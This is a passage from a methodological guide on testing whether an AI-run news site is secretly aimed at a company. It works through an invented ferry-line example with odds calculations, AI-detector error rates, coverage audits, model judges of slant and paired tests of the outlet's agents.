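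When a site's subjects match a PR firm's client list, the overlap should likewise be compared with the overlap for similar firms. Suppose 35% of the site's articles concern the firm's clients. If the client lists of ten similar firms each match 30% of the articles on average, the overlap is weak evidence of targeting. If they match only 5%, chance is a poor explanation. Whoever does the matching should not know which list belongs to the suspected firm.

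Every other sign is harder to check when an outlet doesn't name its writers, owners or funders, but outlets withhold these names for many reasons. According to GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, an article from an international network of investigative journalists, Brown Brothers Media published under more than 50 author personas. The company deleted dozens of fake profiles and articles after reporters contacted it, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It appears to have done this for traffic rather than for a secret client. An honest outlet may also withhold bylines because its writers fear harassment. But it can still name its owner and funders, so a missing owner is usually more suspicious than a missing byline.

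### Combining the signs

Suppose an automated site called the *Quayside Post* writes to Birch, whose managers don't know who runs the site. They guess that one in ten such sites carries out directed searches, which gives starting odds of 1 to 9. They then notice three signs and estimate how common each one is.

| Sign | Outlets running a directed search | Ordinary outlets | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
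| Request for comment includes a finished headline | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Outlet asks clients whether they will stay | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Every unnamed source agrees with the article | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. If the signs are independent within each group, the managers can multiply the starting odds by all three ratios:

1/9 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/9

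Odds of 24 to 9 are a probability of 24/33, or about 73%.

However, the signs probably tend to occur together. Some ordinary outlets are aggressive and may write headlines early, pester clients and quote only people who agree with them. If the signs were statistically independent, 0.15% of ordinary outlets would show all three, compared with 3.6% of outlets running a directed search. If the aggressive outlets raise the first figure to 0.6%, the three signs together are only 3.6/0.6, or 6, times as common in a directed search. The odds of a directed search become 6 to 9, and the probability falls to 40%.

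The starting odds matter just as much. If only one site in a hundred runs directed searches, the same calculations give 20% and 6%. Most AI-written sites may exist to earn advertising money, so a reader who knows nothing else about a site should start with low odds. Birch's managers can reasonably start with higher odds if they know that Alder has paid for attacks before.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. A suspicious person who looks for ten signs will often find a few. If each appears independently at 20% of ordinary outlets, about a third of those outlets will show three or more. Suppose the *Post* shows none of the other seven signs, and each appears at 30% of outlets running a directed search and 10% of ordinary ones. Each absence multiplies the odds of a directed search by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Seven absences reduce the original 73% probability to 31%, even before any allowance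 for overlap between signs.

All these rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. The calculation is still useful because an accuser must estimate how often honest outlets do the same thing. Press officers who receive many requests for comment could supply some of those figures.

### Why AI detectors answer a different question

Johnston and 404 Media both ran suspicious articles through Pangram, but an AI detector cannot show who chose the target or who paid. An Alder employee could write every article against Birch by hand, and the injured passengers at *Birch Watch* might use a model to write all of theirs.

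Newer tools can also estimate where a text's ideas came from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to judge separately who wrote a document's prose and who decided what it would say. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas in 97% of a sample of 860 documents. The source of the ideas is closer to what Birch wants to know, but a verdict of "human ideas, AI prose" would fit a text from either a passenger with a grievance or an executive at Alder.

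AI text is also too common to be much of a clue. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, a group that would normally include a new and obscure outlet. Mainstream newspapers use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) detected it in roughly 9% of articles from summer 2025.

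The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested thousands of human texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared three detectors on passages by 99 authors and on AI imitations of their styles. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of scholarly papers.

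| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI texts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | Most rewrites by one new Meta model |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | None from plain prompts, 10% of imitations |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% from plain prompts, 11% of imitations |
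| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | Under 1% from plain prompts, 18% of imitations |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | Over 96% after an evasion tool rewrote them |

Finding no errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.03%. Pangram reports a lower rate of one error in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). *Pangram 4 review*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, cites a matching rate of 0.0041% on a million English web samples from Pangram's documentation.

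A detector's "human" verdict is much less reliable than its "AI" verdict. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on rewrites by older models and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. These detectors caught over 99% of the rewrites just before one change of model generation, but 3.8% just after it. An operator who wants to look human can therefore switch to a model unfamiliar to the detector or use an evasion tool.

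Detectors can also flag human writing that a model has only edited. When Karr and colleagues had a model polish human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the results. The detector was right that a model had changed the wording, but people had done the research. "Mixed" verdicts need similar caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged far more pre-ChatGPT essays when "mixed" counted as AI. GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold, but only when less confident verdicts also counted.

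Detectors can also disagree with each other, as GPTZero and an older version of Pangram did on 118 of 1,000 articles in the newspaper study. Their scores are also easy to misread. According to eesel AI, Pangram's documentation warns that its AI-assistance score is not the probability that the displayed label is correct. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* reports a common criticism that people treat a probabilistic tool as if its answers were certain.

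Several writers dispute the results of AI detectors. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-written, and he maintains it is all his own work. Some critics argue that detectors are biased against African writers who learned a careful, formal English. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, responds by citing another blogger's test, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. This is good evidence against a large bias, although a detector with a 2% false-positive rate could also flag nothing in a sample that small.

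The psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert faced similar accusations over an opinion article in *The New York Times* that November. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, tested the article and Alpert's work from the 2010s with Pangram, which classified over 70% of the article as AI text and the older work as entirely human. Alpert denied using AI and said that his writing had changed. The contrast with his older work counts against him, but even a correct result would be no reason to think that anyone commissioned his argument.

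### What records can add

Public records are often better evidence than the style or subject of the articles. Company registers can show who a business's directors are and when it was set up. Domain and hosting records may link a site to others, and archived pages can show an owner's name that is no longer on the site. Campaign finance reports and nonprofits' tax filings can reveal payments, and court files sometimes contain contracts and emails.

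Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* used such links to investigate a prolific publisher of misleading articles. Slay News claimed to be based in the United States, but Science Feedback found that it was registered in the United Kingdom. It connected the site with a web designer who had co-founded an IT consultancy, and found that the consultancy had operated another site known for conspiracy theories. After publication, Science Feedback received new information and had to update the sentence describing these links, which shows that even careful tracing can get a person's role wrong.

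A technical feature that sites share is stronger evidence of a common owner if few unrelated sites have it. Thousands of unrelated sites may use the same hosting company, so a shared server is weak evidence, while a private analytics account that appears on only two sites is stronger. Johnston reported that Leading the Future's websites had many legal and technical features in common with those of Targeted Victory's other clients. This supports a link to the consulting firm, but it is not evidence that the clients direct one another's work, because a firm that builds many websites will reuse its templates.

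Filings also tend to show only payments to the first contractor. A political committee may report paying a consulting firm without listing what the firm paid a smaller company to run a news site. Alder could describe its payment for the *Coastal Inquirer* as "research". The filing would then show the payment, but an investigator would still need the contract or a witness to find out what it was for.

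Occasionally an operator admits to taking money. Dinneen (2026), in *Information wars*, exchanged emails with an anonymous man who ran sites imitating local news and said he "gladly" accepted money from oligarchs and others to publish stories. "We believe that money is equally as important as truth," he wrote. Such an admission is better evidence than any pattern in the articles, although an anonymous man may exaggerate. The same article reports that the Uzbek financier Ovik Mkrtchyan won more than £220,000 in damages and costs from the *London Post* and its owner over a damaging story. The *Post* did not defend the case, so the judgment is weak evidence about who, if anyone, paid for the story.

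### The cost of a false accusation

A company that honest reporters have caught doing something wrong has an obvious reason to claim that someone secretly commissioned their work. Birch could point to eight critical articles, a late email and two unnamed sources, and some readers would stop asking whether its boats were safe. The accusation can badly harm a small outlet, which may be unable to prove it has no secret client.

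Disputes over AI detectors give some idea of the harm false accusations can do. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says she believes a false flag lost her a book proposal. The client disagreed, citing experience and fit. McGraw now avoids words and punctuation she used for decades. An outlet that fears accusations of bias might similarly drop a justified series about Birch after the third article.

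The standard of proof should depend on what the accuser plans to do. At 40%, Birch's managers have good reason to ask who funds the *Quayside Post* and to search the company register. At 73%, a public accusation would still have more than a one in four chance of being wrong. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that suspicious submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Likewise, a reader who suspects that somebody has bought a site can stop relying on it without making the suspicion public.

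An accuser who publishes should separate records from inferences, report which signs were missing and ask the outlet for its explanation. Because a funder's enemies can also commission an exposé, the accuser should disclose who funds the accusation, as one of Johnston's readers asked him to do.

### Padding as a disguise

An operator who knows these signs can hide a directed search among unrelated stories. If the *Inquirer* has published eight articles about Birch and two about other ferry lines, 80% of its output concerns Birch. Adding 90 automated articles on the weather, restaurants and school sports reduces that share to 8%. The extra articles cost little and make the site look like an ordinary local paper.

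Padding is not a reliable sign of a client, because genuine local papers print cheap filler too, and sites have long used it to attract readers or advertising revenue. City AM's *The mysterious media moguls behind London’s pink slime propaganda machine* quotes the media lecturer Steven Buckley as saying that such sites began as "a cash grab", when Facebook sent them readers and advertisers paid for the clicks.

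An outsider can get around simple padding by looking only at comparable articles. Eight of the *Inquirer*'s ten ferry articles are about Birch, and adding restaurant reviews doesn't change that. An outsider can also compare the effort behind each article. If the articles about Birch draw on records requests, interviews and months of searching while the others rewrite press releases, the outlet is investigating a much narrower range of subjects than its front page suggests. The operator could respond by adding ferry articles that criticise Alder, but mild complaints about late boats would be less serious than the accusations against Birch, and serious criticism would hurt the client.

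Some signs are hard to hide because hiding them would defeat the purpose. If Alder wants to influence a vote on ferry contracts, the articles have to appear before the vote. Emails asking Birch's clients whether they plan to leave have to reach those clients to do any damage, and any client can forward them to Birch.

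## Measuring slant across everything an outlet publishes

Birch's managers could not tell from an early headline and a few pushy emails whether somebody had directed the *Quayside Post* to target them. A stronger test is to list every safety incident at Birch and at its rival, Alder, and count how many the *Post* covered at each company. This takes weeks, but it uses the outlet's whole output, so an accuser cannot just pick the eight articles that look worst.

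### How to run the audit

Before reading any articles, the auditor should write down which companies, dates and kinds of incident belong in the comparison set, and leave a dated copy with someone else. Otherwise, the auditor can choose whichever baseline makes the coverage look fair or hostile.

Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, set strict rules of this kind. They included an American scandal from 1997 to 2007 only if it was about money, involved a member of Congress, a state governor or a senior federal official, and had led to a formal investigation. An ethics committee's inquiry counted only if it ended in severe punishment. Thirty-two scandals met these rules, 13 involving Democrats and 19 Republicans.

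Next, the auditor should collect the events from a source independent of the outlet. To find scandals, Puglisi and Snyder searched the websites of the FBI and the Justice Department and the department's annual reports to Congress, and deliberately did not use newspapers. A list taken from the news would have left out any scandal that every paper ignored. For the ferries, the auditor could use inspection databases and court filings. Somebody should also grade each incident as serious or minor at this point, because a person who already knows that the *Post* covered an incident may be more likely to call it serious.

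The auditor then gathers everything the outlet published, including deleted articles that survive in web archives, and matches articles to incidents within a fixed period. Puglisi and Snyder counted articles from the month before an investigation of a politician was announced until the investigation ended or the politician resigned or was convicted, acquitted or voted out. They searched for the politician's name near words such as "indict" and "bribe". Because large papers print more of everything, Puglisi and Snyder also estimated each paper's total output by counting articles that contained the word "and".

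Keyword searches mislabel some articles, and the auditor should measure how many. *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) checked 229 articles that a search had labelled as being about unemployment and found that 26 were not. An 11% error rate does little harm if it is the same for both companies. But both ferry lines share their names with trees, so if the *Post*'s gardening column mentions birches more often than alders, a careless search will count those columns as extra coverage of Birch and make it look like the target of a campaign.

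For each incident, the auditor uses written rules to record whether the outlet covered it, at what length, how prominently and with what stance. In one study of news coverage, Pew Research Center counted only stories that were at least 50% about Biden or his administration. Under a looser rule, one sentence in a weekly round-up would count as much as a long investigation. Two people should separately code the stance of the same sample, ideally with the company names blacked out, and the auditor should report how often they agreed.

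### A gap of 60 points that shrinks to 30

Suppose official records list 20 incidents each at Birch and Alder over three years, and the *Post* covered 18 of Birch's and 6 of Alder's.

| Incidents | Birch, covered | Alder, covered |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 14 of 14 | 4 of 4 |
| Minor | 4 of 6 | 2 of 16 |
| All | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The gap in coverage is 60 percentage points. With so few incidents, luck could have made it larger or smaller than the outlet's usual habits would. A standard formula gives the 95% margin of error:

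1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.24

The gap is therefore roughly 36 to 84 points. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

Severity is a better explanation for part of it. Most of Birch's incidents were serious and most of Alder's were minor, and the *Post* covered every serious incident at both companies. To compare the two fairly, the auditor can calculate what the coverage rates would be if both companies had the same mix of incidents. Of the 40 incidents, 18 (45%) were serious and 22 (55%) were minor, which gives:

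Birch: 0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 67% = 82%

Alder: 0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 12.5% = 52%

The gap falls to about 30 points, and all of it comes from minor incidents. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 7 to 52 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the mix of incidents used for weighting. Weighting both companies to Birch's mix (70% serious) would give a gap of 16 points, while Alder's mix (20% serious) would give 43. An auditor could choose whichever mix made the *Post* look more or less biased, so the plan should name the mix in advance. The 54-point gap among minor incidents does not depend on this choice.

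The result depends on six incidents at Birch. If the *Post* had picked its six minor stories at random from the 22 available, four or more would have been about Birch only 2.5% of the time. If it had published one fewer minor story about Birch and one more about Alder, the chance of getting at least that many Birch stories would be 18%, which is too high to treat as evidence of slant. An auditor who also split the incidents by season, route and type of boat would probably find a striking gap somewhere by chance.

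Article length can reveal a slant that this count misses. The *Post* covered all 18 serious incidents, so a yes-or-no measure shows no difference among them. But if the typical article was 1,100 words for Birch and 250 for Alder, the *Post* treated the two companies unequally. The median is safer than the average here because one very long investigation could raise the average.

Small slants are much harder to detect. Suppose an outlet covers 55% of one company's incidents and 45% of another's, with no difference in severity. An auditor would need about 390 incidents at each company for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Birch, with 20 incidents every three years, would take nearly 60 years to reach that number. An operator who slants coverage of a small company only slightly may therefore never leave enough evidence for a statistical test to detect it.

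### Stories considered and dropped

The *Post* did not report 14 minor incidents at Alder. The list does not show whether the *Post*'s agents rejected them or never found them. Puglisi and Snyder describe a similar problem for readers, who see no news about a subject and cannot tell whether nothing important happened or the media chose not to report it.

Researchers have got round this by studying subjects for which a full list of possible stories exists. The political scientist Tim Groeling's list of presidential approval polls, mentioned earlier, was especially good because the television networks had paid for the polls themselves and so must have known the results. Groeling compared the in-house polls of ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News with those they reported on their evening news programmes between January 1997 and February 2008.

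According to Scientific American, CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33% more likely to report such a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report* leaned the other way, and was 67% less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton and 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush. The strength of the evidence varied between networks, and the result for Fox was statistically significant in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three analyses.

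Journalists also select polls for reasons unrelated to party. *News as selection bias* describes research finding that polls with bigger changes were more likely to make the news, even when the changes were within the margin of error. If one president's ratings swing more than another's, that habit alone could make coverage look partisan. Groeling's comparison for CBS largely avoids the problem because the falls and rises were of similar size.

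Puglisi and Snyder compared about 200 newspapers' coverage of 32 scandals with the papers' records of endorsing candidates. They could not know which scandals each editor had considered, but the scandals involved formal investigations of governors and members of Congress, which are hard for a newsroom to miss. Papers that tended to endorse Democrats gave relatively more space to Republican scandals, and papers that tended to endorse Republicans did the opposite. A difference in endorsements as large as that between the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post* was associated with a 26% difference in coverage of Republican scandals relative to Democratic ones.

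The pattern remained after they accounted for the politics of each paper's readers. It also remained when they removed the scandals one at a time, so no single scandal produced it. It appeared in both the news and opinion pages. The effect was small in absolute terms, because only about 2.5 in every 10,000 articles concerned one of these scandals.

Larcinese and his co-authors used official economic figures, which are released on a schedule to every newsroom. They counted stories in more than 140 newspapers from 1996 to 2005, then checked whether papers covered equally bad figures differently under Clinton and Bush. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, papers with a strong record of endorsing Republicans ran about 10% fewer stories on it per month under Bush than under Clinton, while those with a strong record of endorsing Democrats ran about 7% more.

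The same method gave different results on other subjects. Coverage of inflation showed no partisan pattern, and coverage of the budget deficit followed readers' politics instead of the papers' endorsements. Someone who had tested only inflation coverage would have concluded that the newspapers were even-handed. An auditor who finds no slant in the *Post*'s coverage of ferry safety should likewise be cautious about assuming there is none in its coverage of ferry contracts.

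Both newspaper studies compare outlets with one another, so they cannot establish how much coverage a bribery case deserves. Puglisi and Snyder point out that their choice of scandals would be a more serious weakness if they had tried to establish that.

An automated publication may be easier to study this way than a newspaper. The news agency study mentioned in *Fair and Balanced?* used the output of Reuters and the Associated Press as its list of possible stories. If an automated outlet names the feeds its agents monitor, an outsider can subscribe to the same feeds and keep everything that arrives. The outsider would then know which items the agents received, though not how the agents scored them.

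### Letting a model read the articles

Coding stance by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used them to measure slant in 408,464 episodes of American television news from 2013 to 2025. GPT-4o scored segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and a smaller program trained on those scores rated the whole collection. More than 90% of Fox News episodes fell outside the middle range of 40 to 60, compared with about 55% at MSNBC and 30% at CNN.

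Dutta and colleagues checked the scores against trained human raters, who largely agreed with them. They also repeated the main analysis on a random sample of the data using four other models with different political leanings, and the results held. One model's politics are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though all five models could share the same error.

The broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC came out almost exactly neutral, partly because of what they chose to cover. About 75% of their airtime went to crime and to an "other" category that included weather and sport, the two least partisan categories on every station. An outlet can therefore lower its average slant by adding bland material, just as the *Coastal Inquirer* could hide its articles about Birch among restaurant reviews. An auditor should compare stance within each subject before averaging across subjects.

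The choice of measure can also change the result. Earlier research measured slant by the campaign donations of cable stations' guests and found that Fox, CNN and MSNBC all moved to the right after the 2016 election. A measure based on the language of their broadcasts showed Fox moving to the right but CNN and MSNBC moving to the left.

*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that uses a model to label each day's top stories from ten major publishers by topic, tone and political lean. The site measures selection by how much attention each publisher gives a topic, and framing by tone and lean. The researchers accept that there is no true level of bias to check the labels against, so the site compares publishers with one another. People review the model's labels for soundness instead of labelling the articles blind. This is a sensible way to catch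 absurd labels, but a reviewer who has just read a plausible label may accept it when an independent reader would have chosen another.

Some tools rate a whole outlet. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, prompted GPT-3.5 to describe, from its training data, each outlet's position on 16 subjects, such as taxes and immigration, and trained a second program on the answers. The program's label of left, centre or right matched the one from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check for 93.5% of outlets, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common label. With five political categories, the best version was 70% accurate. For factual reliability on a three-point scale, accuracy was 80.6%.

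These impressive figures mostly measure how well a model has learned outlets' reputations. Accuracy was lower for less popular outlets and for those outside the United States. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B directly, it got 87% of outlets right from the name alone but only 75% when they added summaries of five of the outlet's articles. A method that relies on reputation is of little use for a site as new and obscure as Acutus.

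Programs that judge single articles do not have this weakness, but they make more mistakes. In *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents read an article from different angles and debated whether it was biased, and accusations without evidence from the text carried no weight. The agents classified 75.0% of 644 articles correctly, compared with 82.2% for the best program trained on labelled examples. The slant measure in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) correctly sorted over 70% of articles that people saw as clearly partisan. The paper warns that such a program may learn to recognise an outlet's style and mistake it for slant.

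NewsBench, the test behind some of the neutrality scores for AI models given earlier, has the most carefully documented judges. Experts labelled examples under written rules. Developers revised the AI judges' instructions until their verdicts came close to the experts', then tested the judges on new examples. The table gives F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. Both columns have a maximum of 1, but they use different formulas, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

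| What the judge had to decide | Agreement between experts | AI judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way it leans | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| What type of source it cites | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Wilde and colleagues built these judges for chatbots' answers, and using them on an outlet's articles would be awkward. Under their rules, whether an answer is neutral depends on the question, so a model that faithfully argues one side on request can pass. News articles are published without the request that produced them. If the *Post*'s operator had asked for the case against Birch, a judge given that request might approve the article for following it, but without it the judge would have to infer what question the article was meant to answer.

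### When the judge is wrong

If a model judge makes errors at the same rates for both companies, a real gap between them will look smaller. Suppose 50% of the articles about Birch and 20% of those about Alder are hostile, and the judge catches 90% of hostile articles but wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. It will label 50% of the Birch articles and 26% of the Alder articles hostile, so the 30-point gap will look like 24 points.

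Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. If 30% of the articles about each company are hostile, but the judge wrongly flags 25% of the fair articles about Birch because they mention injuries more often, the measured rates will be about 45% for Birch and 34% for Alder. An auditor can partly check for this by swapping the companies' names in every article and running the judge again. That would reveal a bias against the name Birch, but not a tendency to treat any mention of injuries as hostility.

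Wilde and colleagues found a lopsided error of this kind in their factual judge, which too often labelled claims false when experts had accepted them. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements and found the judge's objection correct or reasonable in 60% of them. In one, the judge had rejected an answer that said all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The judge was more reliable than its score implies, but an auditor who counted its verdicts without checking them would still overstate how often an outlet publishes falsehoods.

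Even the definition of bias can change a model's ratings. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans and four models different definitions of bias and the same pool of 300 news articles. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's average rating was 3.77 when linguistic bias meant loaded word choice and 2.97 when it meant demeaning labels.

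When the definition changed, the models' ratings generally shifted 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's. For political bias, the average human rating moved by at most 0.19 points, compared with 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.76 for GPT-4o. An auditor should therefore publish the exact definition used in the judge's prompt and check whether the difference between Birch and Alder still appears under a second reasonable definition.

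Human coders also disagree with each other, so their labels are not a firm standard. In one experiment, people who applied the same definition to the same article agreed only moderately about political bias, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and barely at all about linguistic bias, scoring 0.17. Their own politics had almost no effect on their ratings. A program that matches one person's labels 75% of the time may do about as well as a second person would.

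Models are particularly unreliable at judging whether they have fixed a slant. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini soften ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, for example by replacing an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act with "criticism". They showed a mixture of original and softened headlines to 176 American conservatives. They also had o3-mini play each participant, using that person's age, sex, race and attitudes.

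The simulated conservatives found the softened headlines less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, but real conservatives noticed no significant difference on any of these measures. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, made the same mistake when they played the participants. In a second experiment, o3-mini changed the headlines' framing of the issue as well as their wording, and real conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more. The models still overestimated some of the benefits, and three of them wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

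An automated outlet that checks its own drafts could make the same error every day. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles, highlights biased sentences and offers neutral replacements. The paper reports that the replacements reduced bias by 82% to 92%, but it calculates this from the probability of bias that the system's own detector assigned before and after each change. The figure shows that the detector's scores fell, and readers might see little improvement. If the *Post* advertised a similar score, Birch would have no reason to be reassured.

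### A pattern without an instruction

In the ferry example, the audit would help Birch's managers rebut the likely defence that the *Post*'s coverage reflected more serious accidents at Birch, because the gap lies entirely in the coverage of minor accidents. It would also rebut any accusation that the *Post* ignored serious incidents at Alder, since the paper reported all of them.

It would not show that anybody told the agents to pursue Birch. Perhaps Birch's inspectors put minor incidents online and Alder's release them only on request. A former Birch employee might send the *Post* tips, or the model might have learned to associate Birch with accidents. Puglisi and Snyder studied 200 newspapers and 32 scandals and still declined to conclude that the papers' politics caused the differences in coverage.

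Other outlets' coverage can rule out some of these explanations. If several independent sites also reported four of Birch's six minor incidents and two of Alder's sixteen, the cause is probably something all the outlets share, such as the public records. If only the *Post* shows the gap, the cause is more likely its own sources, model or instructions.

Timing can narrow the possibilities further. Larcinese and his co-authors studied the *Los Angeles Times*, a traditionally Republican paper. Otis Chandler became its publisher in 1960 and wanted to change its reputation. Before 1965, the paper gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Afterwards the difference disappeared. This is better evidence of a publisher's influence than a comparison of papers at one moment, though it concerns a single newspaper in a decade when much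 else changed. For the *Post*, a gap that opened the week after a new funder arrived would be more suspicious than one that had always existed.

Birch's managers can also add the count to the signs they had already weighed, from which they put the chance of a directed search at 40% after allowing for overlap. Suppose, again using invented rates, that a gap this large appears at 50% of outlets running a directed search and 10% of ordinary ones, and that it is independent of the other signs. It would then multiply the odds by five and raise the probability to 77%.

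## Testing an outlet's system from the inside

With the count of ferry incidents, the chance that somebody had aimed the *Quayside Post*'s agents at Birch rose to about 77%, but Birch's managers still had not seen an instruction. Suppose the *Post* now lets an auditor in, either to clear its name or because a court orders it to. The auditor can read the agents' records and run the same agents again on new material.

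### What the records reveal

| Record | What it can reveal that the articles cannot |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of every instruction | When a company or subject first appeared in a prompt, and who added it |
| Source lists | Which feeds and databases the agents monitored, and which ones somebody removed |
| Search queries and opened documents | Whether the agents looked for anything in Birch's favour, or for the same faults at Alder |
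| Rejected stories and drafts | What the agents found and chose not to publish |
| Scores | Whether similar incidents got different marks, and on which criterion |
| Human overrides | Which decisions a person reversed, and who benefited |

The rejected stories could explain why the *Post* never covered 14 minor incidents at Alder. If the incidents never reached the agents, the source list is the likely cause. If the agents received them but scored them lower than similar incidents at Birch, the cause is the scoring rules or the model. If the incidents passed scoring and a person then dropped them, the auditor can ask that person why.

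The order of events can also help show why someone edited a prompt. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes that logs preserve whole sequences, including what an agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which human it consulted. If someone adds Birch to a prompt on Monday and the agents find the first complaint about Birch on Thursday, the search started from a target. If the complaint came first, the edit may have been an ordinary response to news.

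The auditor needs the complete set of instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that a model's developer, the operator and outside contractors can each add a layer of system prompt without seeing the others' layers. They tested six commercial models and found that putting information about demographic groups in the system prompt led to more biased descriptions than putting it in the user's message. An auditor who pastes the *Post*'s instructions into an ordinary chat window may therefore get results that differ from the *Post*'s.

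Before opening any records, the auditor and the outlet should agree on the claim they are checking. "We treat all ferry lines alike" is too vague to check. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. The *Post* might claim that from January to March its agents scored every ferry incident in three named databases under version 7 of the prompt, and that nobody changed a score. One proven exception would contradict this claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every incident. If a necessary record is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable". A settings file alone cannot support the claim, because it shows only what the agents could do.

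### A paired test with invented companies

Records can be incomplete, and an instruction can have an effect that nobody would guess from its wording. A paired test measures the effect directly by running the same system twice on inputs that differ only in the target's identity. The *Post*'s auditor could do it in six steps:

1. Write 50 dossiers, each about a different invented company that works with ferry lines, such as a boat repairer or a caterer. Each dossier contains complaints, inspection reports and some favourable facts.
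2. Make two copies of each dossier. One copy says the company is a partner of Birch, and the other says it is a partner of Alder. Everything else is identical.
3. Set up a sealed copy of the *Post*'s system with the same model, prompts and scoring rules. Its search tool finds only documents from the dossiers, and its emails go to the auditor.
4. Run the whole pipeline on all 100 copies in random order, clearing the agents' memory each time.
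5. Count how many companies of each kind the agents pursue, and note the stage at which they drop the others.
6. Black out the partners' names in the finished articles and have people rate how harshly each article treats its subject.

Suppose the agents pursue 41 of the 50 companies when they are Birch's partners and 22 of the same 50 when they are Alder's. The gap is 82% minus 44%, or 38 percentage points. The usual formula gives the 95% margin of error:

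1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) = 0.17

The gap is therefore roughly 21 to 55 points. The pairs provide a second check. Suppose the agents pursued both copies of 21 dossiers and neither copy of 8. They pursued only one copy of the remaining 21, and in 20 of those cases it was Birch's partner. If the partner's name made no difference, a split at least that lopsided against Birch would happen about once in 95,000 tests.

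The auditor should compare harshness only across the 21 dossiers that produced two articles. The other 20 articles about Birch's partners came from material the agents thought too weak for a story when the partner was Alder. Including them would confuse what the agents chose to cover with how harshly they covered it.

### Why not just swap Birch and Alder?

A simpler test would take a real report about Birch, replace the name with Alder's and run both versions. The result would be hard to interpret, because models learn about real companies during training. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measures the effect of that knowledge by having models judge the same text with the company's name visible and hidden. If Birch has had more accidents than Alder, a model may reasonably rate a report of another Birch accident as more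 credible. An agent with web access might also look up the accident, find that it happened to Birch and reject the Alder version as false.

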